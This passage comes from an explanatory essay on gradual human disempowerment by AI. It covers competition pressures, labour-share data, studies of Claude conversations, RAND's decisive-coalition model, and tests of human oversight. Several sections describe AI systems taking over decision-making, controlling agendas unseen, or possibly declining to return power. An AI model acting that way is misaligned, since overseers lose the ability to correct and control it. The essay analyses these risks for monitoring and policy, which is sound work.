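The charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider protest, but expect governments to use advanced AI to predict and suppress unrest. They also give reasons to doubt that the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check. But those reasons are strongest late in the process, once AI runs much of the economy and the security forces. They apply less to the earlier years, when employers still need workers and police officers can still refuse orders.

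The main argument on the other side is that competition penalises caution. Kulveit and colleagues hold that those who resist the pressure to hand decisions to AI will eventually be replaced by those who don't. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic development could fall behind rivals that rely on AI. Christiano likewise expected that some states might slow down substantially but would then fall behind economically and militarily. If so, the differences between countries that Jedlička describes might not last, because the least cautious countries would gain power over the rest.

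Competition puts anyone who holds back alone at a disadvantage, but it does not make holding back impossible. A law that binds every company in a market removes much of the disadvantage of obeying it, which is how countries came to ban child labour. Countries have no such lawmaker above them, so the argument that competition prevents restraint is stronger for them. Its force still depends on how much a cautious country would lose, which neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Christiano estimates.

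Jedlička's history makes it unlikely that people would lose influence without protest, but it gives much less reason to think that their resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI. Conflict could even make things worse, since Christiano expects a chain of failures to begin during a period of unrest.

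People would probably notice a gradual loss of influence. The more serious dangers are that they fail to coordinate or act too late. Resistance is most promising while institutions still depend on people. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, when the studios could not make their programmes without writers. The same strike would achieve much less if studios could make programmes without them.

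## Which indicators could show that people are losing influence?

People can bargain with institutions only while those institutions need them, so it would help to know how quickly that need is shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that researchers could track over time for the economy, culture and the state. They warn that even now there is often no outside standard for judging how well these systems serve people. Few of their indicators have a published value. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

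### Economic dependence

Labour's share of income has the longest record of these indicators, and the latest figures look alarming. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the US share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since government records began in 1947. In the third quarter, it was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series.

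The 52.8 percent figure can't be compared directly with the 60 percent of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because theirs covers the whole economy, while the government series leaves out farms and most of the public sector. But the government series has itself fallen a long way, from 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

AI can't explain most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income, because it came too early. A chart by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, capital spending and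 restraint in hiring. Daco doesn't regard 50 percent as a floor for the share. In the 1990s a few companies also took the early gains from new technology, and wages caught up as cheaper software spread, but that may not happen again.

If the economy came to depend much less on people's work, labour's share of GDP would probably fall, but for years nobody could be sure that AI was the cause. National accounts have no separate category for AI. If a law firm replaces ten clerks with software, the accounts show lower wages and higher profits, just as they would if the firm had cut its clerks' pay. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

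The closest available figures measure what companies spend on building AI. Roytburg cites data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano showing that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026. These figures show how fast companies are adding AI capacity, but not how much of the economy already depends on it.

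Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. This would be a more direct measure of influence than labour's share of income, because it tracks who decides how money is spent and not just who receives it. No established figure exists, and researchers would first have to define supervision. For example, if a manager gives an advertising program a monthly budget of a million dollars but doesn't approve individual purchases, it is unclear whether that spending is supervised.

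### Influence over decisions and culture

Two indicators of human influence are hard to measure when people and AI work together: the share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes, and the share of widely consumed content that people primarily create. An executive may sign a merger that an AI system recommended, and a novelist may rewrite a chapter that an AI system drafted. Neither indicator has an agreed measurement. Kulveit and colleagues also propose testing how well AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. Those tests could give earlier warning, because a model must be able to influence people before it can do so widely.

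The evidence about individual users is better. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

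A transcript rarely shows what a user believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly looked for conversations that had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left a moral judgement or a personal decision to Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. Others regretted sending what Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

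Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common, especially after May 2025, but they are unsure why. This is weak evidence that people in general were handing over more influence, because a change in which users chose to leave ratings could produce the same trend. A more robust warning sign is that users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect the problem could mistake it for success.

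Low rates in private conversations don't show that institutions are safe, and Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two could be connected. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still employed to do it, so employment figures would not reveal the change.

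### Lobbying, regulation and law-making

Institutional capture, in which a public body comes to serve AI companies or AI systems instead of the public, is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They also want researchers to analyse AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, through which power in one part of society can become power in another.

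None of these indicators has an established measurement either. For law-making there are only anecdotes. For example, Sharma and colleagues observed that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but that doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote. In the United States, lobbying disclosures list clients and sums of money, but not whether a person or an AI system drafted the arguments.

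Another proposed indicator is the complexity of legislation, which researchers could calculate from published texts as a rough measure of whether people can still understand the law. But tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and a short, clear law can still favour the company that wrote it. Comparing final regulations with the drafts that companies submitted would come closer to measuring regulatory capture, because it would show whether the companies got what they wanted.

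### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux ask which groups can settle a decision, which avoids the question of who "primarily" makes it. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision (the term is unrelated to decisive catastrophes). The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

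A simple example, not taken from RAND, is a board of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how their makeup changes as AI systems replace people on the board.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

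With two AI members, the three people can still carry any decision, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the two remaining people can carry or block a decision only with an AI member's support. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so somebody who tracked only its size would see no change.

Size is a more useful indicator when an organisation removes people without giving AI a vote. If the board shrinks from five people to three, two votes are enough to decide instead of three. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway human disenfranchisement and the one in the table AI enfranchisement.

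Agenda control, their remaining pathway, could reduce people's influence without changing the membership count. Suppose that all five board members are people, but an AI system reads 200 job applications and shows them only three. All ten minimal coalitions still consist of people, although the AI has rejected 197 candidates. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three pathways, because people don't know about the options they never saw. A board could check for it by occasionally asking staff to make their own shortlist from all the applications.

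The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can happen without the agreement of all its members, and nobody else's agreement is needed. This condition describes concentrated power, whoever holds it. A human dictator would satisfy it, and if the coalition contained even one person, that person could veto everything. A board of five independent AI members would not satisfy it, because any three members could settle a decision, which makes ten minimal coalitions. If the five were copies of one AI model that always voted the same way, it might make more sense to count them as one member. The terminal state is therefore informative only if we also know who is in the coalition and have a sensible way of counting AI systems.

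Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated.

Boards are easy to analyse because they vote, but in a hospital or a tax office it is often unclear whose agreement settles a case. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles.

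### Adoption is not disempowerment

A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking the AI's recommendations, or that the recommendations have improved. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out the same ambiguity in many of the proposed indicators. Programmers who let AI write all their code might have lost control of their work, or they might be building more of what they want. Boudreaux feels more capable with AI after using it to make apps and simulations that had seemed out of reach.

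Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish losing a skill from losing influence. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars can still reach the chosen destination with satellite navigation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the distinction matters, and their open research questions include how to tell helpful uses of AI from a loss of human influence.

Counting people's options would not show how much influence they have, because they may not know what each option does. The forum post describes an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person could do almost anything, but could not choose what to do. The post therefore suggests checking whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. By this standard, an artist who can produce the picture they had in mind has more control than one who generates many pictures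 and picks the best. However, people can also predict things they cannot influence, as when a prisoner knows what time the guards will come round, so prediction is not enough by itself.

Researchers could also ask people whether they feel they are losing control. Surveys are cheap, and interviews might explain changes that usage figures cannot. But some Claude users approved of potentially disempowering conversations, which is a reason not to rely on what people report at the time. Asking again some months later would identify more of the people who came to regret them.

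The most convincing test in the post is to send human overseers cases that they should flag and count how many they miss. Airports already test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. If AI came to handle 90 percent of a bank's loan decisions, the share of planted errors that loan officers caught would show whether they were still checking the AI's decisions or just approving them.

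A commenter on the post points out that planted errors mostly test for failures that somebody expected. They also don't test what happens after an overseer raises the alarm. A bank might ignore the warning for fear of legal liability, or respond too slowly, so loan officers could catch every planted error and still lack the authority to stop the system. A more complete test would follow a flagged case until somebody corrected it. Even then, a bank that knew its score mattered might train its officers specifically to spot planted cases, which is the problem Christiano describes with measurable goals.

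### Can anyone say how much is too much?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the combined effects of many small disruptions are too complex and unpredictable to track, and replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. Researchers who consider how sectors are connected can look for places where harms add up, which they would have no reason to do if they pictured only one dangerous machine. Computer simulations could then help them work out how one disruption affects another.

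This shows why monitoring would be valuable, but not that it would work. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the necessary systems still need significant development. It is also unclear which early signals would show that a society was close to losing the ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds by combining risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion, and updating them as conditions change, but does not say what they should be. Kulveit and colleagues likewise leave locating the tipping points to future research.

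A model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative illustrates why thresholds could be hard to find. When people can get accurate answers from AI agents, they make less effort to learn, and this erodes a community's shared general knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can be beneficial overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefit. There can also be a tipping point, because shared knowledge lasts only as long as people keep learning. In such a model, better answers could push a community towards the tipping point while users saw the product improving. Only a separate measure of what people still knew would reveal the danger.

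### What a reading would trigger

An indicator is more likely to prompt action if someone has decided beforehand which value calls for it, as with capability thresholds for frontier models. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor their own sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. An energy regulator might learn that power companies were handing control to AI, while a labour ministry learned that few engineers were still training to run the grid by hand. Either finding alone might not be alarming, but together they would show that people could not easily take over again.

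RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the composition of decisive coalitions to its measures of AI risk. They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. These minimums would depend on what makes a decision legitimate in each area and how easily people could reverse it.

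On the five-member board, a minimum could be a rule that no decision passes without at least one person's vote. The three AI members could then no longer decide by themselves. The two people could block a proposal by both voting against it, but they still could not pass anything without AI support. The rule would not stop an AI system from choosing which proposals reached the board, and it would help little if the people approved whatever they saw.

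Moon and Boudreaux's most practical recommendation is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. For example, a tax office could give a random sample of cases to staff who work without AI, and compare their speed and accuracy with the previous year's. The office could run this test without knowing where society's tipping point lies. If the staff could no longer do the work, the office would know that it was losing the option of returning to human decisions, and could retrain them while experienced people were still available to teach. But it would have to keep paying people to practise work that AI does more cheaply.

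Because of costs like this, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". These limits include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or trading in markets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. The more money such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it. For example, a bank could have a person sign every loan but let AI make all the decisions. Competition between countries would also undermine the limits unless most countries adopted them.

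A stopgap can be useful if it keeps people able to act while they look for something better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue faithfully for people's interests. But they write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so it is unclear how long the stopgaps would have to last.
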